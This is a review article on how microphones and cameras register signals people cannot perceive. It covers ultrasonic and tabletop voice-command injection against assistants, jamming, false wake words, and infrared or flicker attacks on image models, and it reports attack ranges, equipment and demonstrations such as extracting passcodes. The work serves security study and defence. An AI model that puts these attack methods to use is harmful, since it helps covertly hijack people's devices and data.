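# Machine perception beyond human senses: inaudible commands, invisible light and devices that wake unasked

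## How machine hearing and sight differ from human hearing and sight

Microphones and cameras register some signals that people cannot hear or see, and their software treats those signals as ordinary speech or scenes. Examples are ultrasound (sound above about 20 kilohertz), near-infrared light just past the red end of human vision, laser light aimed at a microphone, and radio interference. Security researchers call a signal out-of-band when a sensor registers it even though it lies outside the range the sensor's makers intended or is a different kind of energy altogether. The subject also includes a more familiar fault, in which a smart speaker starts recording when nobody has called it.

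In an early experiment, reported in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, Song and Mittal (2017) placed an Android phone in a closed meeting room, two metres from a loudspeaker. They played the command "OK Google, take a picture", shifted entirely above 20 kHz. The phone woke and opened its camera, and its microphone recorded a sound that closely resembled the original spoken sentence. Song and Mittal call the command inaudible because of its frequency. They report no test with listeners, so its inaudibility is an inference, though a fair one for most adults.

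### The sensor chain

A voice assistant is software, such as Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant, that acts on spoken requests. Sound reaches the assistant through a chain of components, which *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes in detail. The first is a transducer, which turns sound into voltage. Most phones use a MEMS (micro-electro-mechanical systems) microphone, a tiny silicon transducer with a thin membrane that bends as the air pressure changes. The bending changes the capacitance between the membrane and a fixed plate, which produces an alternating voltage.

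An amplifier boosts the microphone's voltage, and a low-pass filter removes frequencies above about 20 kHz. A digitiser then measures the remaining signal at regular intervals, typically 44,100 or 48,000 times a second. Preprocessing software discards any remaining frequencies outside human hearing, along with stretches too quiet to contain words. The rest goes to a speech recogniser or, in newer assistants, to an audio language model, which is a large language model that takes sound as input.

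Engineers design each stage on an assumption about the one before it:

- **Amplifier:** the voltage from the membrane represents audible sound.
- **Filter:** any ultrasound that gets in is still at an ultrasonic frequency when it arrives.
- **Digitiser:** the filter has done its work. Sampling can represent frequencies only up to half the sampling rate, and anything faster shows up in the recording as a false lower frequency, an effect called aliasing.
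- **Preprocessing:** whatever lies in the audible band was audible in the room.
- **Model:** a speech-like waveform is speech, from someone who wanted the device to act.

In Song and Mittal's meeting room, filtering out ultrasound did not stop the inaudible command. A microphone's membrane and amplifier do not scale their output in exact proportion to their input, and this non-linearity created a copy of the command at ordinary speech frequencies before the signal reached the filter. The filter removed the ultrasound but let the copy through. Every later stage then processed the copy as designed, although nobody had spoken the command aloud.

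Cryptography does not solve this problem. In *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, the first survey of the field, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020; online November 2019) point out that engineers have largely solved secure communication between digital components but have no way to authenticate the measurement itself. A digital signature can show that a recording came from a particular microphone, but not that a person spoke. For an attack to succeed, the outside signal must get into the circuit and the digitiser must turn it into something meaningful. The digitiser's sampling circuit also acts as a low-pass filter, which should help, but its cut-off is often far above the sampling rate.

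### What people and sensors can register

The standard range given for human hearing is 20 to 20,000 hertz (Hz), including in *Normative Data of Extended High Frequency Audiometry in Normal Hearing Subjects* (Luengrungrus, Thanawirattananit and Teeramatwanich, 2024). Few adults can hear the whole range. In *Extended high-frequency audiometry in healthy adults with different age groups*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2021) tested 162 healthy people at one medical centre and measured the share of ears that responded to each tone.

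| Age | 16 kHz | 18 kHz | 20 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 100% | 78.3% | 52.2% |
| 31–40 | 64.0% | 20.0% | 8.0% |
| 41–50 | 38.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 51–60 | 30.8% | 2.6% | 0% |
| 61–70 | 16.1% | 0% | 0% |

The general population probably hears less well than the participants Wang and colleagues tested, since they excluded smokers and anyone with a history of noise exposure. *Extended high-frequency audiometry in older adults* covers 334 people aged 60 and over. More than 93% of their ears responded at frequencies up to 11.25 kHz, and the share fell at 12.5 and 14 kHz. These results also overstate how well older people hear, because the study admitted only people who could hear at least three of the high test tones.

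Whether near-ultrasound (roughly 16 to 20 kHz) is silent depends on the listener. *DolphinAttack* avoided the 18 to 20 kHz band because children can still hear it. Some people can detect tones above 20 kHz, up to about 28 kHz, if the level exceeds roughly 100 decibels.

Microphone datasheets give the same range as human hearing, 20 Hz to 20 kHz, but the membrane also vibrates at frequencies outside it. The software that processes the signal often keeps a narrower range than people hear. Apple's "Hey Siri" detector uses 16,000 samples a second, according to a company article quoted by 9to5Mac, which excludes everything above 8 kHz. The machine's extra range is therefore in the membrane and amplifier. The recogniser never receives ultrasound as such, so it has none to reject.

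In *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added low-frequency sound to recordings and gave them to six audio language models. In the worst case, a model's accuracy at naming the speaker's emotion fell from 75% to 8%, and its score on more general questions about audio fell by 14 points. Listeners rated the audibility of the altered clips at 1.33 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 1.17 for clean ones. Random noise reduced accuracy on the emotion task nearly as much, to 12%, so the low-frequency sound differs mainly in that people do not notice it. These tests were simulations, and in a real room the sound's effective range would depend on the power of the source and how much of the sound reached the microphone.

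Human sight covers wavelengths from about 380 to somewhere between 750 and 780 nanometres. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) explain that the CMOS image sensors found in most phones, cars and webcams also register near-infrared light from 780 to 1,000 nanometres. This light appears red, purple or magenta in the picture. A cut-off filter in front of the sensor can block it, but some cameras lack one. *Seeing nonspectral colors with single wavelength stimulation in two-photon vision* reviews evidence that people can see pulsed infrared lasers at up to 1,200 nanometres, because two photons absorbed together can act on the eye like one photon of half the wavelength. The low-power infrared LEDs that Kühr and colleagues use remain invisible to people.

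Eyes and cameras also differ in speed. Most CMOS sensors read an image row by row, a scheme called a rolling shutter, and each row collects light for far less time than the eye averages over. *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks* (2023) gives the eye's side of this as a simple product:

$$I_{\text{eye}} = D \times I_{\text{source}}$$

D is the fraction of each cycle for which the lamp is on. To the human eye, a lamp that is on half the time looks like a steady lamp of half the brightness. A camera records some rows of the picture while the lamp is on and others while it is off, so the picture shows stripes. *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) puts the human flicker limit at around 70 Hz and says that cameras easily capture flicker at a few kilohertz.

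The human limit for seeing flicker is less certain than the attack papers suggest. In *Humans perceive flicker artifacts at 500 Hz*, Davis, Hsieh and Lee (2015) had ten viewers in their twenties, two of whom had co-written the paper, watch flickering light on a wall. When the light was uniform, they stopped seeing flicker near 65 Hz, in line with textbook values. When the image contained a sharp edge and alternated with its own inverse, the median viewer still noticed flicker above 500 Hz, probably because the eye makes small rapid movements across the edge. *Anomalous contrast as an adaptive violation of the Talbot-Plateau law* reports a similar effect. Its viewers stopped seeing flicker in small solid squares just under 50 Hz but reported it in outline letters at rates up to 250 Hz.

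*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls its flickering lamp invisible based on the usual estimate that people stop seeing flicker somewhere between 50 and 90 Hz. This is probably right for a lamp that lights a sign evenly, but it is less certain for a small bright source seen by a moving eye.

### Four kinds of gap

There are four ways a machine can register or act on something that people nearby miss. It may have a wider range than human senses, respond to the wrong kind of energy, pick up detail that people do not notice, or falsely match an input to a pattern its software is designed to detect.

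Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, give the most systematic account of signals that fall outside a sensor's intended range or carry the wrong kind of energy. An out-of-range signal has the right kind of energy at the wrong frequency or strength, such as ultrasound at a microphone or light so bright that an optical sensor sticks at its maximum reading. A cross-field signal has a different kind of energy from the one the sensor is meant to detect. When a laser drives a microphone, for example, the light produces heat, the heat moves the membrane, and the movement produces a voltage. Xiao and colleagues list seven kinds of energy (acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical) and look for any path of conversions from the attacker's signal to an electrical output.

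A possible attack path becomes a threat only if each conversion along it is efficient enough. Ordinary radio interference, for instance, rarely affects the inside of a MEMS sensor, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that the parts are too small to pick it up. *SenTrojan* (2026) notes that lasers can put voice commands into microphones and electromagnetic interference can create false touches on touchscreens, but that these effects are hard to sustain once the signal stops.

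Manufacturers mostly do not look for these responses. They test whether a sensor is accurate within its intended range, and their tests for electromagnetic interference cover only certain frequencies. As a result, datasheets do not mention how the sensor responds to anything outside those tests.

Other signals are within the range of human hearing or sight but carry detail that people do not notice. Song and Mittal describe earlier attacks that garbled spoken commands until people could no longer understand them but speech recognisers still could. Anyone nearby heard a strange noise and might have grown suspicious, but would not have known that it contained an instruction. Pictures can also hide content, for example in fine detail that changes the image when software shrinks it for a model.

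People may both hear and understand the sound that causes a false match. For example, someone on television says a word that resembles "Alexa", and a smart speaker across the room starts recording. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen would not count this, or the garbled commands, as out-of-band. They reserve the term for adversarial manipulation that uses an interface not meant for communication and makes the digitised value differ from the true physical quantity. This excludes audible sound at a microphone and a flame held to a thermometer, because in both cases the sensor correctly measures what is there.

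That boundary makes sense for a study of hardware flaws. For the people in the room, though, a false match is much like an ultrasonic command. They heard the television, but they do not know that it activated a device.

### The wake word

The wake word is the phrase, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri", that is meant to start recording and processing. To detect it, a device must process sound all the time, so privacy depends on how the device limits which sound it keeps. According to Amazon (2023), its Echo speakers hold a short stretch of sound in temporary memory, continuously overwrite it, and check it for the acoustic pattern of the wake word. They send no audio to Amazon's servers unless they detect that pattern or somebody presses the action button.

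Apple's *Hey Siri* describes a very small speech recogniser that runs constantly. It estimates which speech sounds are present at each instant and combines the estimates into a score, which measures its confidence that someone said "Hey Siri". Siri wakes if the score is high enough. A later Apple design adds further checks after this low-power detector: one re-examines the phrase, another verifies whether the enrolled user spoke it, and another analyses the whole utterance to weed out false triggers.

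Amazon does part of its wake-word checking after a device has started streaming. Under Amazon's *Wake Word Verification Requirements*, the device streams as soon as its own detector fires and includes half a second of earlier sound. Amazon's servers then check for the wake word again and discard the utterance if they cannot find it. According to Amazon's *Enable Wake Word Verification*, the servers respond to a false wake by telling the device to close the stream and turn off its blue lights, if it has them. The second check limits what happens to the recording, but some sound from the room has already left the device by then. These are the companies' own descriptions of their designs, not measurements of how often devices wake by mistake.

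### Attack, accident and supervision

In signal injection, somebody deliberately sends physical energy to a sensor to make it register something that is not there. False wakes are usually unintended, and the physics used in signal injection can also cause errors by accident. *Invisible Perturbations* (2020), which uses modulated light to make an image classifier give an answer of the attacker's choosing, notes that ordinary lamps on mains electricity can also put flicker patterns into pictures. System developers told Xiao and colleagues that vibration sensors mounted at certain spots on a circuit board gave inaccurate readings because the board itself resonated.

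A manufacturer can estimate how often accidents will happen by testing a device in a sample of the conditions it will normally meet. Such testing can miss attacks, because an attacker chooses the frequency, the moment and the target, and will look for conditions that the sample left out.

Either way, the people nearby are poorly placed to step in. Someone who hears a stranger tell their phone to place a call can cancel it, but an onlooker in Song and Mittal's meeting room would have seen a camera open and had to guess why, perhaps suspecting a stray touch or a software bug. According to the *DolphinAttack* paper, designers commonly assumed that an alert user would catch anyone trying to misuse a voice assistant. Its experiments undercut that assumption because the commands were silent and could also dim the screen and lower the volume, removing much of what a user might have noticed afterwards.

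Amazon tells customers that they will always know when Alexa is listening to a request, because a light comes on or a tone sounds. The light helps only someone who is looking at the device, and neither cue shows what the device received. Low-frequency interference with an audio language model may produce no cue, because its only symptom is a wrong answer and users are used to getting wrong answers from these models.

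## How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

A microphone's membrane and its preamplifier, which boosts the membrane's voltage about tenfold, distort ultrasound before it reaches the low-pass filter, so the filter does not stop a silent command. The form of the distortion determines how clear the resulting speech is and how far away the sender can be.

### Where the distortion arises

The effect requires a membrane that moves at ultrasonic frequencies and enough distortion to rise above the circuit's noise. Roy, Hassanieh and Roy Choudhury tested both conditions in *BackDoor* (2017). They played a 60 kHz tone to a microphone circuit and detected it clearly in the signal just before the filter. Pairs of ultrasonic tones produced a new tone at the difference between their frequencies, well above the noise. When they played 45 and 50 kHz tones together to phones, a laptop, a smartwatch,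 a video camera and hearing aids, every device recorded a 5 kHz tone.

Part of the distortion comes from the microphone's geometry. The capacitance between the membrane and the fixed plate varies as one over the width of the gap. Narrowing the gap by a tenth raises the capacitance by 11%, while widening it by a tenth lowers the capacitance by only 9%, so the voltage swings further one way than the other. Honzík and Novak (2024), in *Reduction of Nonlinear Distortion in Condenser Microphones Using a Simple Post-Processing Technique*, write the output voltage as

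$$u = K_0\,(y - y^2 + y^3 - \dots)$$

where y is the membrane's displacement as a fraction of the gap and K₀ is a constant for the microphone. The squared term dominates the distortion. Honzík and Novak's model matched a MEMS microphone's squared-term distortion up to about 120 decibels, but they tested it with audible sound, so their results do not give the size of the term at 40 kHz.

In their results, the squared term is also present at 1 kHz, which complicates the common explanation, given by Roy and colleagues, that microphones are linear for audible sound and non-linear above about 25 kHz. The distortion of an audible sound is much fainter than the sound itself, but when the sound is ultrasonic, the filter removes the original and leaves only the distortion.

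Researchers also differ on which component is responsible. *Rebooting Ultrasonic Positioning Systems for Ultrasound-incapable Smart Devices* (2018) and *Phoneme-Based Proactive Anti-Eavesdropping with Controlled Recording Privilege* (2024) attribute the effect to the amplifier. In the DolphinAttack experiments, Zhang and colleagues sent a 2 kHz tone on a 20 kHz carrier and measured the microphone's output before it reached the preamplifier. The 2 kHz tone was already present in the output of both a MEMS microphone and an electret microphone, an older type, taken from a headphone. A MEMS package usually contains a small amplifier chip, so the test does not fully isolate the membrane.

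Either way, an electrical filter acts too late, so engineers who must measure sound close to strong ultrasound act on the sound before it reaches the membrane. *Design, analysis, and experimental validation of a stepped plate parametric array loudspeaker* (2025) describes an acoustic filter fitted to the microphone. *Non-intrusive MEMS microphone sensing of acoustic field state in resonant acoustic levitators* (2026) uses a smaller opening for the sound.

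### From carrier to voice

A simple model is enough to show how speech comes out. Let s be the sound at the membrane and write the output, before the filter, as

$$\text{output} = k_1 s + k_2 s^2$$

Here k₁ is the ordinary gain and k₂ is a much smaller number that measures the distortion. Cubed and higher terms are usually weaker still.

The first term only makes the sound stronger or weaker. The second multiplies the sound by itself. Multiplying two waves of different frequencies produces one wave at the difference between the frequencies and another at their sum, so tones at 40 and 50 kHz produce tones at 10 and 90 kHz. Multiplying each tone by itself also produces one at double its frequency, 80 or 100 kHz. Only the 10 kHz tone gets through the filter.

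To carry speech, a sender varies the strength of a steady ultrasonic carrier, as an AM radio station does with a radio wave. For a single tone in place of speech, the sound is

$$s = (1 + m\cos\omega_m t)\cos\omega_c t$$

where ω_c is the carrier's frequency, ω_m is the tone's (both in radians per second) and m, between 0 and 1, sets how deeply the tone varies the carrier's strength. Since cos²x equals ½(1 + cos 2x), squaring gives

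$$s^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + m\cos\omega_m t)^2\,(1 + \cos 2\omega_c t)$$

Everything that contains cos 2ω_c t lies near twice the carrier frequency, and the filter removes it. It also removes the whole of k₁s. What remains is

$$\frac{k_2}{2}(1 + m\cos\omega_m t)^2 = k_2\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{m^2}{4}\right) + k_2 m\cos\omega_m t + \frac{k_2 m^2}{4}\cos 2\omega_m t$$

The first part is a constant voltage, which carries no sound. The second is the original tone, with amplitude k₂m. The third is a second harmonic, a tone at twice the original frequency, with amplitude k₂m²/4.

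For example, when a 1 kHz tone modulates a 30 kHz carrier with m = 0.8, the microphone receives the carrier at 30 kHz, with amplitude 1, and two sidebands at 29 and 31 kHz, with amplitude 0.4 each. None of the sound in the air is at 1 kHz. Inside the microphone, each sideband mixes with the carrier to produce a 1 kHz tone of amplitude 0.4·k₂, and the two add up to 0.8·k₂. The sidebands, which are 2 kHz apart, also mix with each other to produce a 2 kHz tone of amplitude 0.16·k₂. Both totals match the formula.

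This works only if the carrier is present. Without it, the sidebands could mix only with each other, and the microphone would record a 2 kHz tone instead of a 1 kHz tone.

Real speech contains many frequencies. If v is the speech signal, the same algebra leaves (k₂/2)(1 + 2v + v²), so the recording contains a copy of the speech plus an unwanted v². In *Inaudible Voice Commands: The Long-Range Attack and Defense*, Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018) found that v² is fairly weak and mostly lies underneath the speech, so speech recognisers can still identify the words. Some of v² falls below 50 Hz, where a human voice has almost no energy, so a defender can use energy in that range as evidence of an attack.

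### Why the range is short

If the ultrasound arrives at half the amplitude, the squared term falls to a quarter. Each decibel the ultrasound loses on its way therefore weakens the recovered speech by two decibels.

Sound weakens as it spreads out and as the air absorbs it. Away from a small source, spreading halves the amplitude each time the distance doubles. Absorption depends heavily on frequency. At 1 kHz and 20 °C it is only 5.6 decibels per kilometre, according to DSPRelated's *Air Absorption*. In *Weather conditions determine attenuation and speed of sound*, Goerlitz (2018) calculated the absorption of bat calls on July evenings in a German town as about 0.5 decibels per metre at 20 kHz and about 3 at 80 kHz. The 80 kHz figure varied by about a decibel per metre with the weather.

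These figures give a rough estimate of what is lost when a device moves from one metre to five metres from the source:

| Signal | Spreading | Absorption | Loss in the recorded speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sound at 1 kHz | 14 dB | 0.02 dB | 14 dB |
| Speech on a 20 kHz carrier | 14 dB | 2 dB | 32 dB |
| Speech on an 80 kHz carrier | 14 dB | 12 dB | 52 dB |

At the lower carrier frequency, the square law causes most of the extra loss, while at 80 kHz absorption contributes a similar amount. The estimate somewhat overstates the loss close to the source, because ultrasonic loudspeakers emit a narrow beam that spreads less at first.

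The range is therefore about the size of a room. Suppose a silent command is 12 decibels stronger than the recogniser needs at one metre. Even without absorption, it would lose that margin by two metres, whereas ordinary speech with the same margin would lose it by four. Solid barriers shorten the range further. Roy, Shen and colleagues could reach devices inside a house through open windows, but closing the doors and windows stopped the attack.

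### Loudspeakers that give themselves away

An attacker can try to make up the loss by playing the ultrasound louder, but a loudspeaker's membrane and amplifier distort in the same way. The squared term then produces the command inside the loudspeaker, which plays it into the room as audible sound. This leak also grows with the square of the drive amplitude, so doubling the amplitude makes the leak four times as strong.

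In a listening test by Roy and colleagues, seven people aged 27 to 38 sat one to three metres from the loudspeakers and rated what they heard from 0 (silence) to 10. They gave a 0 to plain pairs of tones, to noise and to signals that varied the carrier's frequency instead of its strength. They began to notice the AM-style signal as the level rose, and rated it 0.68 at the highest setting, against 3.06 for an equally strong audible version. The researchers call their system completely inaudible, which was true for the signals they chose to use. But simple voice commands of the kind derived above use AM, the only type of signal in the test that listeners heard.

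According to Roy, Shen and colleagues, earlier attacks stayed quiet by keeping the power low, which limited them to about 1.5 metres from an Amazon Echo. One way to extend the range is to play the carrier and the speech sidebands from separate loudspeakers, so that they first mix inside the microphone. The loudspeaker playing the sidebands still leaks v², a garbled sound that doesn't contain the command. Roy, Shen and colleagues reduced this leak by dividing the speech among many small loudspeakers.

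People might be able to hear ultrasound if it is loud enough. Roy and colleagues write that human ears lack this kind of non-linearity, but the 2018 paper, which shares three authors with *BackDoor*, leaves open whether powerful ultrasound could trigger it in the ear.

### From parametric loudspeakers to BackDoor

Roy and colleagues trace the idea to a theory published in 1957 by the physicist P. J. Westervelt, which led to work on how air mixes strong sounds. A parametric loudspeaker relies on this mixing. It sends out a narrow beam of ultrasound, and the air along the beam acts as the non-linear component, producing a sound that people in the beam hear but people beside it do not. Bennett and Blackstock demonstrated the effect in the 1970s, and Holosonic Research Labs began selling such loudspeakers in the early 2000s, according to *MEMS Microphones as Ultrasonic Transducers* (Niu, Liu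 and colleagues, 2026).

Air mixes ultrasound beams weakly. The difference tone grows with the square of the beams' amplitude and with the distance they travel together (Dash and Arvanitis, 2025, *Acoustic Holography in the Megahertz Frequency Range with Optimal Lens Topologies*), so producing much sound takes strong beams and some distance. Niu and colleagues built a tiny parametric loudspeaker from 28 microphone chips, half playing 83 kHz and half 93 kHz. It produced a 10 kHz tone of about 35 decibels, far quieter than conversation, which is about 60. They could hear it only with an ear directly in front of the device.

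A microphone used to measure such a loudspeaker produces the same difference tone internally, so the readings have to be corrected. *Subwavelength registration of skull-compensating acoustic holograms via nonlinear parametric array feedback* (2026) calls this effect pseudo-sound and models it in an underwater microphone with the same two-term equation as above. Niu and colleagues corrected for it by subtracting 10 decibels from their readings, a figure they took from an earlier study and did not measure themselves.

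*BackDoor* used a distortion that acousticians had treated as a measurement error to get signals into a microphone. A parametric loudspeaker turns ultrasound into sound that people can hear, but Roy and colleagues wanted the sound to appear only in the microphone's circuit. They used the effect to send data to an ordinary phone, at 4,000 bits per second over one metre, and to block recordings. They did not try spoken commands. Song and Mittal did so later in 2017, as did *DolphinAttack*, and the next section covers the results on commercial products. In 2018, *Rebooting Ultrasonic Positioning Systems for Ultrasound-incapable Smart Devices* put the distortion to another harmless use, letting phones that cannot record ultrasound pick up ultrasonic location beacons.

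### Jamming microphones

A jammer puts noise on the ultrasonic carrier instead of speech. People nearby can't hear it and can go on talking, while any microphone in range records the noise on top of their voices. A strong ultrasonic tone also makes the voices fainter on many microphones. These have automatic gain control, a circuit that turns down the amplification when the input is loud, and it responds to the ultrasound before the filter removes it.

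To test their jammer, Roy and colleagues used one phone as a hidden microphone and another to play 2,000 common English words, slightly louder than normal conversation. With the jammer on, listeners and speech-recognition software recognised fewer than 15% of the words in recordings made up to 3.5 metres away. White noise would have had to reach 97 decibels, about as loud as a jackhammer, to have the same effect. At a tolerable volume, it left 76% of the words intelligible.

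Later tests showed that a jammer's effect depends heavily on its aim. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Ultrasonic Microphone Jammer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) placed phones one metre from a $750 commercial jammer. When it pointed straight at a phone, speech-recognition software got nearly every word wrong. When the phone was more than 50 degrees off to the side, the error rate fell to 30–40%, compared with about 30% with no jammer. Even within the beam, turning the jammer by two degrees could change the signal by 5 to 10 decibels. The jammer's 24 kHz transducers also leaked a disturbing audible noise.

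A person who fears a hidden microphone does not know where to point a jammer. Chen and colleagues arranged the transducers in a ring on a bracelet, so that they face many directions and the wearer's movements shift the blind spots. But a jammer can also affect microphones other than the hidden one. Roy and colleagues warn that the same signal could silently disable hearing aids or stop people from calling the emergency services during a robbery.

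## Silent commands to voice assistants

In 2017 two research teams independently used ultrasound to give phones and smart speakers voice commands that people in the room were not meant to hear. Both attacks had a short range, and playing the ultrasound louder to extend it also made the loudspeaker leak audible sound. Later researchers increased the range with large arrays of loudspeakers, which are hard to hide, and then looked for ways to do without them. Most solutions reduced one of these problems but made another worse.

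### The first tests on commercial products

Zhang and colleagues tried DolphinAttack on 16 products, including iPhones, Android phones, an Apple Watch, an Amazon Echo, laptops and an Audi Q3. Their silent commands started a FaceTime video call, switched a phone to airplane mode and operated the car's navigation system.

The often-quoted range of almost two metres applies to only two of the products. An iPhone 4s accepted a full command at 175 centimetres and the Echo at 165. Half of the products had a range of 30 centimetres or less, and an iPhone 6 Plus did not accept a full command at any distance. Hardware explains much of this variation, since iPhones all using Siri had ranges from 4 to 175 centimetres.

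In these trials, Zhang and colleagues had already switched the assistant on by hand, and they counted a success when its transcript matched the command word for word. That test is stricter than necessary for a phrase like "turn on airplane mode", which an assistant could act on after recognising a keyword or two, but a correct transcript of the Echo's command, "open the back door", does not show that a lock would open. They tested the wake phrase separately, and it worked on every product that had one, though the iPhone 6 Plus responded only at 2 centimetres.

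Noise interfered more with long commands than with short ones. With an Apple Watch 20 centimetres from the loudspeaker, the airplane-mode command worked every time in office noise, 80% of the time in café noise and 30% in street noise. "Hey Siri" still worked 90% of the time in street noise.

Most of these results came from laboratory equipment. A portable version, which played the commands from a phone, had a range of 2 centimetres, or 27 centimetres with an added amplifier and ultrasonic transducer.

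Song and Mittal sent silent commands through a home stereo amplifier and a tweeter, a loudspeaker made for high notes. A Nexus 5X Android phone turned on airplane mode in all 50 attempts at three metres. An Echo added milk to a shopping list in 40 of 50 attempts at two metres. Song and Mittal attribute the Echo's shorter range to the plastic covering its microphone.

Song and Mittal also found that raising the power 2.6 times extended the range about 1.6 times on both devices, to 3.54 metres on the phone and 2.39 metres on the Echo. Range grew roughly with the square root of power, so doubling it takes about four times the power, which also makes the loudspeaker leak more audible sound. They describe their commands as inaudible, but Roy, Shen and colleagues say that the attack reached three metres only by becoming partly audible.

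### More loudspeakers, more distance

In 2018, Roy, Shen and colleagues tried to send inaudible commands further without leaking audible sound. They built an array of 61 small ultrasonic loudspeakers and divided the speech into narrow frequency bands, which they spread across the loudspeakers. Each loudspeaker still distorted its band, but the distortion of a narrow band falls mostly at very low frequencies, where human hearing is poor. Dividing the speech lowered the leak from almost 5 decibels above the threshold of hearing to 5 to 10 decibels below it. These figures come from comparing the sound with a standard hearing curve, which is weaker evidence of inaudibility than a listening test.

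The team sent 984 commands to an Echo and 200 to two phones, a Galaxy S6 and an iPhone 5S, while other loudspeakers played household and office noise. The wake word worked half the time at 7.3 metres on the Echo, 8.2 on the iPhone and 9.1 on the Galaxy. Complete commands had a slightly shorter range. The paper's main figure for range is 25 feet (7.6 metres), and the researchers say only their amplifier's power limited it.

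The DolphinAttack group also extended the attack's range in a 2019 follow-up. Ning, He and colleagues (2025) report in *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* that this system used 40 loudspeakers and reached 19.8 metres on an iPhone X, up from about 1.7, and 10 metres on an iPhone SE. It needed a signal generator and a separate power supply, both too bulky to carry unnoticed.

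### Through the tabletop

Ultrasound can also reach a phone through the table it is lying on. In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) attached a transducer to the underside of a table. The transducer is a disc 22 millimetres across and costs about $5. Its vibrations spread along the tabletop in all directions, and some pass through the phone's body to its microphone. The phone can face any way, and objects on the table do not block the signal.

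To check that the sound was not travelling through the air, the researchers plugged one phone's microphone opening with cotton and tape. This stopped an airborne attack that had previously worked, but the attack through the table still succeeded.

The attack worked on 15 of 17 phones placed 30 centimetres from the disc, including an iPhone X, a Pixel 3 and a Galaxy S9. It failed on a Huawei Mate 9 and a Galaxy Note 10+, both of which have curved backs. When Yan and colleagues installed the same operating system on the Note 10+ and a vulnerable phone, the attack still failed on the Note 10+, so its body probably damped the vibration. The attack also failed on the Amazon Echo and Google Home, whose microphones sit further from the table.

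The paper's longest distance is 30 feet (9.1 metres), at which a Pixel obeyed every command. The "table" in that test was a strip of aluminium six inches wide and less than a millimetre thick. On more ordinary surfaces:

- **Glass and steel:** the attack worked across the whole tabletop, 85 and 95 centimetres.
- **Fibreboard:** the range was at most 50 centimetres.
- **Plastic:** the attack failed.
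- **Glass with a tablecloth:** a polyester cloth made little difference, but a cloth with a non-woven backing stopped every command.

*SurfingAttack* also demonstrated two-way exchanges. In one demonstration, a silent command turned the phone's volume down, a second had Google Assistant read out a text message containing a one-time passcode, and a microphone under the table picked up the reply. In another demonstration, the phone called a friend of its owner, and a synthetic copy of the owner's voice asked for a laboratory's access code.

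Conversation in the room interfered mainly with dictation. Short commands still worked at least 90% of the time when people talked loudly near the phone, but when a command dictated a text message, nearby speech above 65 decibels almost always ended up in the message too.

The equipment is cheap and works without a clear path through the air, but someone has to place it under the right table beforehand. In most of these tests, only the disc was small, because a bench-top generator supplied the signal.

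### Using the victim's own loudspeaker

In *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)*, Xia, Chen and Xu (2023) removed the need for the attacker's own equipment. They hid the command in an app, web page or video that the victim's device plays. The attacker can be anywhere, as long as the victim opens the app or page while an assistant is within range.

The attack has two versions. In one, a computer plays the sound and another device, such as an Echo, responds from up to 4.6 metres away. In the other, a phone's loudspeaker plays it to the phone's own microphone. This is harder because assistants mute or lower the loudspeaker once they have processed the wake phrase, so the attacker has to use the brief interval before then. Dark Reading's *Hey, Siri: Hackers Can Control Smart Devices Using Inaudible Sounds* reports that the team's videos showed attacks on iPhones, Android phones, Google Home,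 Amazon Echo and Microsoft's Cortana.

Ordinary loudspeakers cannot play sounds much above 22 kHz, so the commands have to fit between 16 and 22 kHz. Hearing tests by Wang and colleagues showed that people in their twenties can usually hear the lower part of this range, although Xia and colleagues call the range inaudible. Whether someone would notice the command depends on their age and how loudly the device plays it.

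The iPhone 6 Plus, which had largely resisted DolphinAttack, also resisted this attack. Xia and colleagues traced its resistance to a low-gain amplifier, which weakens the microphone's distortion.

### A long-range device in a travel bag

In 2025 Ning and colleagues got a range similar to that of the 61-loudspeaker array with 12 loudspeakers and two batteries, which fit in a small travel bag. They placed a 3D-printed acoustic metamaterial in front of the loudspeakers. This structure has features smaller than the wavelength of the sound, which block the audible leak and concentrate the ultrasound into a beam.

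The tests covered 12 devices, including an iPhone 14 Pro and a fifth-generation Echo Dot, and used a command to send a text message. The average success rate was 76% at 8.85 metres. Without the metamaterial, the same loudspeakers reached only 2.72 metres on average. Because a single attempt often failed, the transmitting device sent each command five times. The full sequence muted the phone, gave the command, checked the result and restored the volume. It succeeded in 47 of 50 trials.

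The evidence that people cannot hear this device is stronger than for most earlier devices. In a very quiet room, 42 volunteers aged 8 to 30 listened at various distances, and only a few heard anything, all within half a metre. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that the air still produces some audible sound inside a beam about 12 degrees wide. Someone holding the target phone may well be in that beam.

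The researchers also tested the attack on phones carried by people who were walking. It worked at least half the time at up to 6.2 metres when the phone was in the person's hand, and at up to 4.1 metres when it was in a pocket and the person was walking briskly. The device also reached a phone in a neighbouring building 8.6 metres away, but the researchers say it does not send commands well through walls, windows or curtains, so an attack between buildings would probably need an open window.

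### Do newer products still respond?

The distances in these papers are hard to compare because each team defined success differently. The table covers the attacks that use dedicated equipment.

| Attack | Longest distance | Result at that distance | Newest product tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack, 2017 | 1.75 m | Exact transcript, with the assistant already on | iPhone 7 Plus (2016) |
| Song and Mittal's test, 2017 | 3.54 m | No success rate given; 50 of 50 commands at 3 m | Nexus 5X (2015) |
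| 61-loudspeaker array, 2018 | 9.1 m | Wake word half the time | Galaxy S6 (2015) |
| SurfingAttack, 2020 | 9.1 m, along a metal strip | Every command | Galaxy Note 10+ (2019), which resisted |
| Metamaterial device, 2025 | 9.2 m | 90% of commands, on an iPhone 14 Pro | iPhone 14 Pro (2022) |
| SUAD, 2025 | 1.58 m, through wood | Half of commands | Huawei Mate X6 (2024) |

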